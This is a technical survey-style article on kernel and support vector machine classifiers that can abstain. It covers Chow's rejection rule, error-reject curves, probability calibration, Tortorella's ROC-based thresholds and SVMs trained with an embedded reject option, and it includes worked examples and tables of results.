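# Kernel and support vector machine methods that let a classifier abstain

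## When a classifier should decline to answer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a scanned character as a particular digit, or an X-ray as "tumour" or "no tumour". Ordinary classifiers label every input, including those on which they do little better than guess. A classifier with a reject option can abstain, and the input then goes to a person, a slower program or a further test. Abstaining is useful when a wrong label does more damage than the extra handling. The idea is old. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted a survey in which Laveen Kanal pointed out that postal address readers could be worth installing even if they rejected a substantial share of the mail, because they sorted so many other letters correctly.

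From the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, much of the research on abstaining classifiers built on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Other methods from those years estimated how common inputs are near a point, or drew a closed boundary around each class's training examples and abstained on inputs that fell outside. Most of this work starts from a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1957 and developed further in 1970. The rule is optimal for a classifier that has the exact probability of each class at every input. Real classifiers never have these exact probabilities, and the methods differ largely in what they use instead.

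### Chow's rule

Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing makes some characters ambiguous, so in a 1957 paper he added a "reject" output alongside the outputs for the characters. He assigned a penalty to each pairing of a true character with a decision, so reading a four as a nine could carry a larger penalty than reading it as an asterisk. He showed that, for each character, the best machine calculates the expected penalty of every decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest.

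Two classes and three prices are enough to see how this works. Let a correct label cost 0, a wrong label cost 1 and an abstention cost d, the rejection cost. Write η(x) for the probability that the label is +1 given the input x. At that input, the average cost of each option is:

- label +1: 1 − η(x)
- label −1: η(x)
- abstain: d

Suppose a wrong label has loss 1, a correct label has loss 0, abstaining has loss d, and η(x) is the probability that input x has the positive label. Abstaining minimizes the expected loss when η(x) lies between d and 1 − d. Outside that range, the classifier should return the more probable label. This is Chow's rule, and the inputs inside the range form its rejection region. No other rule has a lower expected loss, because the total is an average over inputs, each decision can be made separately, and Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss at every input. Chow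 also proved that, among all rules with a given rejection rate, this kind of rule makes the fewest errors.

The smaller of η and 1 − η is never above 1/2, so when d is above 1/2 the band is empty and guessing beats abstaining. For n classes, the classifier compares d with one minus the largest class probability, and Chow's 1970 paper puts the limit on d at 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten digits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives the limit as 1/n, which agrees with Chow only when n is 2. Chow's figure is the right one, because a random guess among ten digits is wrong nine times in ten.

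If every error costs the same, we can set the cost of a correct label to 0 and the cost of an error to 1 without losing generality. If an error costs w_e, a rejection w_r and a correct label w_c, then the rescaled cost of rejection is d = (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c). A bank that loses $10 on a misread cheque and pays $2 to have a clerk look at one has d = 0.2. Recent work such as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* dates the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper, though Chow had already used all three costs in 1957.

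### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. Half of the inputs belong to class +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to class −1 and follow the same distribution centred on −1. The ratio of the two densities at x is exp(2x), and since the classes are equally common, Bayes' formula gives

η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

When d = 0.2, the rule abstains where η(x) is between 0.2 and 0.8. It reaches the upper limit where exp(2x) = 4, at x = 0.693, and by symmetry the lower limit at x = −0.693. So the classifier abstains when |x| is at most 0.693 and otherwise labels x by its sign.

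Without a reject option, the best classifier labels every input by the sign of x and mislabels 15.9% of them. With the option, the best classifier abstains on 33.4% of inputs and mislabels 4.5%, which is 6.8% of the inputs it labels. The expected loss falls from 0.159 to 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.334 = 0.112.

In a batch of 1,000 inputs, Chow's rule abstains on 334. The sign of x would have given the right label on 221 of these and the wrong one on 113. Abstaining still lowers the total loss, because at 0.2 each the 334 abstentions carry the same loss as about 67 errors and prevent 113. Some common measures leave out the loss assigned to an abstention. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one called "combined quality", the share of all inputs on which the classifier either gives a correct label or withholds a wrong one. It in effect penalizes withholding a correct label as much as giving a wrong one.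 In this example Chow's rule scores 73.4%, and the classifier that never abstains scores 84.1%. With two classes, abstaining cannot raise the expected score of a classifier that always picks the more probable label, because each label it withholds is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

### The error-reject curve

Lowering d widens the rejection region. The same two distributions give these figures:

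| Rejection cost d | Abstains within this distance of 0 | Share of inputs rejected | Errors, share of all inputs | Errors, share of labelled inputs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.424 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
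| 0.05 | 1.472 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.040 |

The error-reject curve plots the share of errors against the share of rejected inputs. Chow plotted errors as a share of all inputs. Later authors more often report accuracy on the labelled inputs, together with coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label (66.6% at d = 0.2). In the row for d = 0.2, the same classifier has an error rate of 4.5% over all inputs and 6.8% over the labelled ones, so it matters which convention a paper uses.

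The first rejections remove the most errors per input rejected. Raising the rejection rate from zero to 9.8% removes one error for every 2.2 inputs rejected, while raising it from 52.1% to 67.5% removes about one for every 14. Chow proved the general result that, where the curve is smooth, its slope at the point for rejection cost d is exactly −d. An input on the edge of the rejection region has probability d of being mislabelled, so rejecting a thin slice of such inputs removes errors at the rate d. A user who knows d can therefore choose the point where the slope is −d. Otherwise, they can set the rejection rate by how many cases the staff can handle and read the resulting error rate off the curve.

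The error-reject curve need not be smooth. In another of Chow's examples, the two classes follow flat distributions that overlap on one interval, and one class is twice as likely as the other throughout the overlap. Every input there is equally doubtful, so the rule rejects either the whole overlap (37.5% of inputs, no errors) or none of it (12.5% errors). To reach rates in between, it must reject inputs in the overlap at random.

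Chow also thought the slope was useful in practice, because adding up the slices gives the whole error rate from the rejection rates alone. This requires only unlabelled inputs and the class probabilities at each, but the result is only as accurate as those probabilities. Chow proposed testing them by computing the curve from the assumed distributions, measuring it on labelled data, and revising the assumptions if the two disagree.

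Two classifiers are easy to compare if one's curve is better at every rejection rate. Hendrickx and colleagues report that some authors compare the areas under the curves when they cross. The area averages over all rejection rates, including ones nobody would use, so when the cost d is known, the expected cost at that d seems the better guide.

### When η is only an estimate

Everything so far assumes that η is known exactly. Chow wrote in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to get, and in most applications the class probabilities come from a model fitted to limited data. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) studied the effect of errors in these estimates in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. Their example also has two normal distributions on a line, and the estimate is good far from the overlap and poor inside it. If the estimate is too high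 for one class and too low for the other, the rule accepts inputs it should reject on one side and rejects inputs it should accept on the other, so no single threshold corrects both errors.

The running example shows how much this can raise the expected cost. Suppose the classifier learned from data in which class +1 was about 2.7 times as common as class −1, but the classes are equally common in use. Its estimate of the probability of +1 becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2x − 1)), and Chow's rule with d = 0.2 now abstains between −1.193 and 0.193. The rejection rate barely changes, at 32.8%, but errors rise from 4.5% to 6.5% of all inputs and the expected cost rises from 0.112 to 0.131, which removes more than a third of the benefit of abstaining. Two thresholds restore this benefit. If the classifier accepts the label +1 only when its estimated probability is above 0.916, and the label −1 only when its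 estimated probability is above 0.595, it abstains exactly where |x| is at most 0.693.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class and showed that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. That guarantee is weak, because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. In their experiment on pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, class thresholds did better than the single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%, with both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. But they tuned the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they reported results for, and their method had five thresholds to tune where Chow's had one, so some of the gain may come from fitting to the test set.

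### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

At x = 6, the formula gives η(6) = 0.999994, so Chow's rule returns +1. Yet the two distributions together produce a value of 6 or more only about once in seven million draws, so a training set of ordinary size would have nothing near it. A broken sensor or an input from a third class may well be the better explanation for a 6, but Chow's rule cannot account for either because it treats the two classes as the only possibilities.

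At x = 0, by contrast, η is exactly 1/2, and more data would not help. Inputs near 0 are already the most common, because the combined density of the two classes peaks there. Abstaining at 0, where the classes overlap, is ambiguity rejection. Abstaining at 6, because the input is unlike the training data of every class, is outlier rejection, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection.

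They tie the distinction to the standard decomposition of a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the overlap between the classes. Bias is the systematic error of a model too simple for the data, such as a straight boundary where the true one is curved. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set. Their ambiguity rejection covers high noise and high bias, and novelty rejection covers high variance. Ambiguity rejection is therefore somewhat broader than in Chow's setting, where η is known exactly and there is no bias. They also treat the two types as mutually exclusive, although in practice an input can lie both in a sparse region and close to a boundary.

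Outlier rejection never helps in the running example, which assumes that every input comes from one of the two distributions. Abstaining at 6 gives a loss of 0.2, while labelling it gives an expected loss of about 0.000006. Outlier rejection helps when the inputs in use differ from the training data, which is fairly common. The survey describes a program that scores sleep stages and was trained only on adults. Its accuracy was 77.7% on adults and 66.8% on children. A rejector that compared each recording with the training data withheld the predictions for most of the children. For a long time, though, ambiguity got most of the attention. Hanczar and Sebag complained in *Combination of One-Class Support Vector Machines for Classification with Reject Option* that most existing methods handled ambiguity and ignored outliers.

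### Support vector machines

Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the standard form of the SVM in 1995. In its simplest version it computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per feature of the input, and b is a constant. The sign of the score gives the label, so the boundary lies where f(x) = 0. On either side of it run the parallel surfaces f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1, and the distance between them, 2/‖w‖, is the margin. Training chooses w and b to minimise

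½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The first term favours a wide margin. The terms in the sum are the hinge loss. An example on the correct side and outside the margin contributes nothing. A positive example with a score of 0.4 contributes 0.6, and one with a score of −0.5, which is on the wrong side, contributes 1.5. The constant C sets how much margin the training will give up to reduce these penalties.

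The solution depends only on the examples that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. These are the support vectors, and retraining without the other examples would give the same boundary. The score then takes the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

a sum over support vectors with positive weights αᵢ. K is the kernel function, a measure of similarity between two inputs. With K(x, z) = x·z the boundary is flat. With the Gaussian kernel K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) it can curve, because each support vector then affects the score mainly in its own neighbourhood, whose size γ controls.

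"Kernel" has another meaning in statistics, which can confuse people who read both literatures. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, the kernel, on every training example and adds up the bumps to estimate how common inputs are at each point. This kernel often has the same Gaussian formula as the one in an SVM, up to a constant. But the density estimate gives every example the same positive weight, while the SVM computes a score for choosing a label by giving most examples no weight and the support vectors positive or negative weights according to class.

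An SVM can abstain by returning no label when |f(x)| is at most a threshold δ. Chow's rule requires a probability, though, and the SVM score is not one. How the threshold treats unfamiliar inputs also depends on the kernel. A flat-boundary SVM trained on the running example gives x = 6 a larger score than it gives nearly any training example, so it accepts x = 6. A Gaussian kernel with a narrow bump makes every K(xᵢ, 6) close to zero, so the score is close to b, and the classifier abstains only if b happens to be small.

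### Where the rejector sits

A survey by Hendrickx and colleagues sorts the literature on classifiers that can abstain, including SVMs, by how the part that abstains relates to the part that assigns labels. It first appeared in 2021, and *Machine Learning* published the final version in 2024.

A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier. It computes a value r(x) from the input alone and blocks the input when the value is below a threshold. The value may be an estimate of how common such inputs are, or the output of a one-class model, which learns a boundary around the training data without using labels. Such a filter works with any classifier, including one already in service, and saves computation on the inputs it blocks. However, it shares no information with the classifier. In the running example, a density filter would block 6 and let 0 through, so people use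 separated rejectors mainly for outliers.

A dependent rejector bases rejection on the classifier's output. The simplest example is the threshold δ on an SVM score. Other methods convert the score to a probability first, train several classifiers and count how often they agree, or perturb the input slightly and check whether the label changes. This design too can be added to a trained classifier, and it suits ambiguous inputs because the classifier's output carries information about η. It can also detect outliers if the classifier models the density of each class, as some do.

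An integrated rejector is a single model that learns the labels and the rejection region together, with abstention as one of its outputs. The boundary between the classes can therefore take account of where the model will abstain, which it cannot do if the threshold is set after training. The drawback is that an integrated rejector may need retraining from the start when the cost d changes, whereas a dependent rejector usually needs only a new threshold. According to the survey, this retraining can make tracing a full curve of accuracy against rejection rate too computationally demanding.

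## Reject thresholds on a trained SVM: Tortorella's ROC rule

A trained SVM with a reject threshold δ on its score abstains on a band of inputs on both sides of the separating surface. If the surface is flat, the band extends a constant distance δ/‖w‖ on each side.

Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024) still used this scheme in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*. They put one threshold on each side of the boundary and, after training, chose the pair that minimises the training errors plus a weight times the share of rejected training examples. They wanted to explain rejections to the specialist who receives them. Because the band around a flat boundary is defined by two linear inequalities, a solver can find a minimal set of feature values that guarantees rejection whatever the other features are. A weakness of their method is that it counts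 errors on the training data, so if the SVM separates the training examples perfectly, there are no errors to remove and the best band is empty.

### What the hinge loss does not estimate

The band would match Chow's rule if |f(x)| grew steadily with the distance of η(x) from 1/2. Nothing in SVM training ensures that. Consider a single input whose probability of label +1 is η. For a score f between −1 and +1, the expected hinge loss there is

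η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2η)f.

This is a straight line in f, so the minimum is at f = +1 if η is above 1/2 and at f = −1 if it is below. Going past ±1 only raises the loss. The best score is therefore the sign of η − 1/2, which is +1 for both η = 0.51 and η = 0.99. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule abstains on the first input and labels the second.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule does not need the exact value of η. At d = 0.2, it is enough to know whether η is below 0.2, above 0.8 or in between. The minimiser of the hinge loss shows only whether η is above 1/2, which determines the label but not whether to abstain.

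How much this matters depends on how flexible the SVM is. In the running example, where the two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, a linear SVM cannot produce a step. With enough data its score converges to f(x) = 1.434x, which increases with x, as η does. A band with δ = 0.994 is then exactly Chow's rejection region for d = 0.2, and δ = 1.575 gives the region for d = 0.1. The user still has to find these values of δ from data, because the SVM's output does not determine which δ corresponds to a given d.

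With a very flexible kernel and enough data, the score approaches +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x. Any δ below 1 then rejects almost nothing, and any δ slightly above 1 rejects everything. Practical SVMs fall between these two cases, depending on the kernel, the constant C and the amount of data.

### Turning the score into a probability

One repair is to estimate η from the score and then apply Chow's rule. John Platt proposed the best-known way of doing this. After training the SVM, Platt, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

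P(y = +1 | x) ≈ 1/(1 + exp(A f(x) + B)).

A and B are the values that make the observed labels most likely. Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer ones to avoid extreme probabilities when the classes separate cleanly. With N₊ positive examples, the positive target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2). Training the kernel classifier on the likelihood from the start instead gives probabilities directly, but nearly every training example then keeps a non-zero weight, so the classifier is slower to run. On three data sets, Platt found that an SVM with a sigmoid estimated probabilities about as well as a kernel classifier trained this way.

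The sigmoid translates d into score thresholds. It also lets the reject band be centred away from zero, since the estimated probability is 1/2 at f = −B/A. For the flat-boundary SVM in the running example, the sigmoid fits perfectly, with A = −1.395 and B = 0. But any function of the score gives the same probability to two inputs with the same score, so no sigmoid can separate a doubtful input from a clear one if the SVM maps both to +1.

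James Kwok addressed a different weakness, which is that an SVM predicts with one set of weights although a limited training set is compatible with many. Kwok (1999), in *Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, interpreted SVM training as an approximate search for the most probable weights in a Bayesian model and placed a normal distribution over the weights around that solution, so the score at each input has a spread as well as a central value. Kwok averaged the class probability over this spread and, following David MacKay's earlier work on neural networks, called the average the moderated output. The moderated output equals 0.5 exactly where the SVM score is zero, so the predicted labels do not change, and a larger spread pulls it towards 0.5.

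In Kwok's artificial two-class problem, the moderated output became less certain away from the training data, while a fitted sigmoid stayed confident there. A threshold on the moderated output can therefore reject some outliers as well as ambiguous points. The moderated output also gave the test labels a higher likelihood than the sigmoid, but Kwok fitted that sigmoid by squared error with a penalty, so this was not quite a test of Platt's procedure.

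Results on real data were more mixed. On a seven-class image-region task with 210 training and 2,100 test examples, the moderated output made fewer errors than the raw score, and rejecting uncertain examples lowered the error further. On Reuters news stories, with 9,603 training and 3,299 test documents, a threshold of 0.5 gave 92.2% precision (the share of assigned categories that were correct) and 78.5% recall (the share of true categories found). This threshold gives the SVM's ordinary decisions, because an output of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero. In categories with few training documents, the spread was so large that almost every output was close to 0.5. In categories with many, the spread was too small to make much difference, and the output again depended on the score alone.

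### A confidence level for gene-expression data

In an early application, *Support Vector Machine Classification of Microarray Data*, Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (1998) set a reject band with very few examples. They used 38 training samples and 34 test samples to distinguish two types of acute leukaemia from the activity of 7,129 genes. The SVM abstained when a sample was too close to the boundary, and they set the cut-off by a confidence level.

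They assumed that the two classes were equally common and that their scores were mirror images, so they only had to estimate the distribution of the absolute score. To do this, they left out each of the 38 training samples in turn, trained on the other 37 and recorded the score of the one left out. The confidence level at a cut-off was one minus the estimated distribution function, which is the estimated share of samples scoring beyond the cut-off. A level of 95% thus means that about 5% of samples like the training ones would fall inside the reject band, not that a label has a 95% chance of being right. The training set could hardly have provided an error rate, since the SVM classified all 38 left-out samples correctly.

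They repeated the test with all the genes and with smaller sets of the most informative ones:

| Genes used | Errors without rejection | Cut-off on the absolute score | Confidence level | Rejected | Errors with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,129 | 1 | 0.1 | about 93% | 3 | 0 |
| 999 | 0 | 0.08 | about 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.08 | about 95% | 2 | 0 |
| 49 | 2 | 0.165 | about 93% | 4 | 0 |

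Over the four versions, nine abstentions removed three errors, which is worthwhile if d is below 1/3. The earlier method of Golub and colleagues labelled 29 of the same 34 samples correctly and rejected five, two of which it would have got wrong. The SVM results look better, but a true error rate of 9% is still compatible with no errors on 31 labelled samples.

### Tortorella's rule

Francesco Tortorella, an engineer at the University of Cassino, proposed a method that does not estimate η and needs only the classifier's scores on labelled examples and a list of costs. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) presents it for any classifier with two classes, positive (P) and negative (N), that outputs a degree of confidence in P.

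The rule uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a threshold t, the true positive rate TPR(t) is the share of positive cases that score above t, and the false positive rate FPR(t) is the share of negative cases that do. As t falls from the highest score to below the lowest, the point (FPR(t), TPR(t)) traces the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

To abstain, the classifier needs two thresholds, t₁ and t₂. It labels a case N if its score is below t₁ and P if its score is above t₂, and rejects it if the score is in between. The user supplies five values: CTP and CTN for correct positive and negative labels, CFN for a missed positive, CFP for a false alarm and CR for a rejection. Tortorella counts benefits as positive and losses as negative, and the best thresholds maximise the average value per case, called the utility.

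The useful step is that the utility splits into separate parts for the two thresholds. Suppose the classifier starts by rejecting everything, for a utility of CR. Labelling the low-scoring cases N changes the utility by an amount that depends only on t₁, and labelling the high-scoring cases P changes it by an amount that depends only on t₂:

U(t₁, t₂) = CR + U₁(t₁) + U₂(t₂)

U₁(t₁) = p(P)(CFN − CR) FNR(t₁) + p(N)(CTN − CR) TNR(t₁)

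U₂(t₂) = p(P)(CTP − CR) TPR(t₂) + p(N)(CFP − CR) FPR(t₂)

Here p(P) and p(N) are the shares of the two classes, FNR = 1 − TPR and TNR = 1 − FPR. Each part is a weighted sum of FPR and TPR, so all the points on the ROC plane that give it the same value lie on a straight line. The slopes of these lines are

m₁ = −p(N)(CTN − CR) / (p(P)(CFN − CR)) for t₁, and

m₂ = −p(N)(CFP − CR) / (p(P)(CTP − CR)) for t₂.

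The best t₁ is at the point where a line of slope m₁, moved down from the upper left, first touches the ROC curve. A line of slope m₂ gives t₂ in the same way. On a finite sample the curve is jagged, and the line always touches it on its convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary over the points. Each threshold is therefore at the corner of the hull where the edge on the left is steeper than the line and the edge on the right is shallower.

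The rule allows rejection only if m₁ is smaller than m₂. Otherwise, one of the two labels is always at least as good as abstaining. For example, suppose the utilities are −50 for a miss, −25 for a false alarm, 25 for a correct negative, 50 for a correct positive and −12.5 for a rejection. Then m₁ is 1.865 and m₂ is 0.373, so the rule never rejects. Even when the probability of P is 1/3, where the two labels are equally good, either label has an expected utility of zero, which is better than −12.5.

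### The diabetes example

Tortorella tested the rule on a public data set of 768 Pima women, 268 of whom had diabetes. The classifier was a small neural network, not an SVM, trained on 80% of the cases. He used part of the remainder to draw the ROC curve and the rest as the test set. The hull had these corners:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Slope of the edge leading to this corner |
|---|---|---|---|
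| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 13.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

In one of his seven cost settings, a missed case of diabetes is worth −200, a false alarm −100, a correct negative 25, a correct positive 50 and a rejection −12.5. Subtracting the rejection value, CR, from the others gives −187.5, −87.5, 37.5 and 62.5. So m₁ = (500 × 37.5)/(268 × 187.5) = 0.373 and m₂ = (500 × 87.5)/(268 × 62.5) = 2.611. The slope m₁ lies between 0.38 and 0.09, which gives t₁ = 0.10, and m₂ lies between 2.89 and 1.92, which gives t₂ = 0.70. The network labels a woman healthy below 0.10 and diabetic above 0.70, and abstains in between.

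On the test set, the classifier abstained on 49% of both the women with diabetes and those without. It missed 6% of the women with diabetes and wrongly classified 12% of those without as diabetic. Tortorella reports that the utility rose from −7.231 without rejection to −4.000 with it.

The published rates reveal a slip in that comparison. They reproduce −4.000 exactly if one adds the average utility of the diabetic women (4.375) to that of the healthy women (−8.375), with no weighting for how common each group is. The figure without rejection does include the weights, as the formula requires. The same slip affects all three settings in which rejection was possible:

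| Value of a miss / false alarm | t₁, t₂ | Share rejected | Utility without rejection | With rejection, as published | With rejection, weighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 / −50 | 0.20, 0.25 | 17% | 9.151 | 16.125 | about 5.0 |
| −200 / −100 | 0.10, 0.70 | 49% | −7.231 | −4.000 | about −3.9 |
| −400 / −200 | 0.10, 0.90 | 62% | −39.996 | −26.125 | about −10.7 |

The conclusion still holds for the middle setting. When errors are penalized most, the gain is much larger than Tortorella reported, and when they are penalized least, the gain becomes a loss. That loss is uncertain, because the rates given for the classifier without rejection (0.38 and 0.88) exactly match a corner of the hull and may not come from the test set.

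The sample was also small. Every rate on the hull is a multiple of 1/26 or 1/50, so the whole curve evidently comes from 26 diabetic and 50 healthy women. The slope 0.373 is just below that of the edge with slope 0.38, so one more healthy woman scoring between 0.10 and 0.20 would have moved t₁ to 0.20.

Tortorella applied the rule to SVMs in 2004. He argued that the SVM's ROC curve contains all the information needed to find the best thresholds, so the scores need not be converted to probabilities. He tested the rule on several data sets with different kernels, used the Wilcoxon rank sum test to check whether differences in cost were due to chance, and concluded that the rule was effective. These tests are stronger evidence than the single split of the diabetes data, and they concern SVMs directly. In *A ROC-based Reject Rule for Dichotomizers* (2005), he reported the same conclusion for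 several other kinds of two-class classifier.

### When the ROC rule and Chow's rule coincide

The two rules are closely related because a condition on the slope of the ROC curve is also a condition on a probability. The slope at threshold t is the density of positive cases at that score divided by the density of negative cases. Multiplying it by p(P)/p(N) gives the odds that a case with that score is positive. In the diabetes example, m₁ corresponds to odds of 0.2, or a probability of 1/6, and m₂ to odds of 1.4, or a probability of 0.583. Comparing expected utilities directly gives the same limits. Labelling a woman healthy beats rejection when her probability of diabetes is below 1/6, and labelling her diabetic beats rejection when it is above 0.583.

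Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, showed that Tortorella's rule is equivalent to a generalised Chow's rule that allows unequal costs, provided the classifier's probabilities are exact. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, the proof uses an invariance property of the ROC curve's derivative. If the probabilities are only estimates, Chow's rule still treats them as exact, while the ROC rule uses the error rates that the scores produce on labelled data.

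In the running example, the classifier learned from data with too many positives, which shifted its rejection region at d = 0.2 to the left. The inflated probabilities still rank the inputs correctly, so the ROC curve is unchanged. For equally common classes, the ROC rule uses the slopes m₁ = 0.25 and m₂ = 4, which the curve has at x = −0.693 and x = 0.693. The rule therefore recovers the right region without correcting the probabilities, but it needs the true class shares because p(P) and p(N) enter both slopes.

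In the experiments of *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007) found Chow's rule unsuitable when the probability estimates were unreliable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also reports that the ROC rule does better on real data, and proposes a variant for users who cannot state their error costs. These users instead set a limit on the rejection rate of each class, and the method finds the two thresholds by stepping along the ROC curve from its two ends.

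### Separate thresholds for each class

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto presented their class thresholds at the same conference as Tortorella's first paper, in the same year. With two classes, these are two thresholds on one score, so they cover much the same set of rules as Tortorella's, provided that an estimated probability of 1/2 falls inside the rejection region. Tortorella minimised a cost for two classes, whereas Fumera and colleagues maximised accuracy on the inputs the classifier labels, for any number of classes and under a limit on the rejection rate.

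With many classes there is no ROC curve to slide a line along, so they searched for the thresholds step by step. The search starts with thresholds so low that nothing is rejected. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when no change improves accuracy without breaking the limit. They noted that this greedy search may miss the best set of thresholds. Their proof that class thresholds can match or beat a single one applies to the best set, so it doesn't guarantee this for the set the search finds.

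A limit on rejections is often easier to state than a cost for them. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, applied such a limit to two-class ROC analysis. One of his examples is an analyst who can check only a limited number of intrusion alerts per minute. His "bounded-abstention" model minimises the cost per case it classifies while abstaining on at most a chosen share of cases. A second model sets a maximum for that cost and minimises abstentions.

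Tortorella also worked out when abstaining is worthwhile if the two kinds of error have different costs. If correct labels cost nothing and rejection costs the same for both classes, the rejection cost must not exceed the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. When both errors cost 1, the limit is the familiar 1/2. When a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the limit is 0.91, so rejection can be worthwhile even when it costs nearly as much as a false alarm.

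On 15 public data sets with equal error costs, a limit of 10% abstentions cut the cost per labelled case by 31% on average, and a limit of 50% cut it by 68%. The thresholds carried over reasonably well to new data, where the 10% limit gave an actual abstention rate of 11%. Pietraszek compared his ROC method with "cautious classifiers", which abstain within a window of estimated probabilities. His method was significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons and worse in 5. At the 10% limit, the cautious classifiers raised the cost by 32%.

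The model that fixes the cost instead of the rejection rate was less stable. On a diabetes data set, Pietraszek asked for a 50% reduction in cost. The classifier abstained on 89% of cases, and the cost rose by 20% on average and varied very widely between runs. The classifier labelled so few cases that a handful of errors could decide the result.

All these methods choose thresholds on a score that training has already fixed. In the running example, the very flexible SVM gives every positive x a score near +1 and every negative x a score near −1. Its ROC curve has a single corner, at a false positive rate of 0.159 and a true positive rate of 0.841, between edges with slopes 5.30 and 0.19. At d = 0.2, the lines of slope 0.25 and 4 both touch that corner, so the ROC rule never abstains. Its expected cost stays at 0.159, compared with 0.112 for Chow's rule. At d = 0.1, the ROC rule rejects every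 input and has an expected cost of 0.100, compared with 0.070 for Chow's rule. Platt's sigmoid does no better, because at best it assigns a probability of 0.841 to every positive x.

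## Fixing the rejection region during training: Fumera and Roli's SVM

Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, two of the three researchers who had proposed a separate threshold for each class, decided that thresholds should not be chosen after training. *Support Vector Machines with Embedded Reject Option* (Fumera and Roli, 2002) describes an SVM that learns its boundary and rejection region in the same training run.

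### The argument from structural risk minimisation

Fumera and Roli base their argument on structural risk minimisation, Vladimir Vapnik's principle for choosing a model from limited data. Vapnik proved that, with high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most the error rate on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the richness of the set of classifiers that training searches, because a richer set is more likely to contain one that fits the training data by luck. The principle is to minimise the sum of the training error rate and the penalty. With flat boundaries, requiring a wide margin limits the richness of the set, which is one justification for the SVM.

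A classifier with a reject option should minimize the error rate plus d times the rejection rate. This sum depends on the boundary's direction, its position and the width of the reject band, so Fumera and Roli argued that training must choose all three together. If a reject threshold is added to an SVM after training, training sets the direction as if every input had to receive a label, and d is taken into account only afterwards.

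For example, suppose a program can use one of two medical tests. Test A is right for 90% of patients, but its results don't show which patients it gets wrong. Test B is always right for 70% of patients and gives an uninformative middle reading for the rest, so guessing is wrong for half of those. Without rejection, A has a 10% error rate and B has 15%, so training picks A. At d = 0.2, abstaining cannot reduce A's expected loss of 0.10, because each answer has only a 10% chance of being wrong. Rejecting B's middle readings lowers its expected loss to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so training that includes d would pick B.

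The argument is weaker for a model that estimates η accurately near d and 1 − d, since thresholding that estimate already gives Chow's rule. Vapnik's guarantee is also only an upper bound, so a classifier with a lower bound can still do worse on a particular problem.

### The classifier and its test

The rejection region lies between two parallel hyperplanes, flat surfaces that become lines when there are two features. It has the same shape as the band around a thresholded SVM, but training sets both its direction and its width. The penalty for a training example is 0 if the example is on the correct side of the band, d if it is inside, and 1 if it is on the wrong side. Training balances the total penalty against the width of the margin. Standard SVM solvers cannot handle this problem, so Fumera and Roli wrote a special algorithm.

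Fumera and Roli tested the classifier on character recognition and reported a better trade-off between errors and rejections. According to Sousa (2012), in *Multicriteria Learning on Ordinal Data*, the baseline was a single SVM with a reject threshold, which is the right comparison for their argument. But they described the results as preliminary, and one recognition task is little evidence for a general claim about training. The code that Fumera later gave to Sousa worked only with flat boundaries, so it can't be used for the flexible SVMs on which thresholds fail worst.

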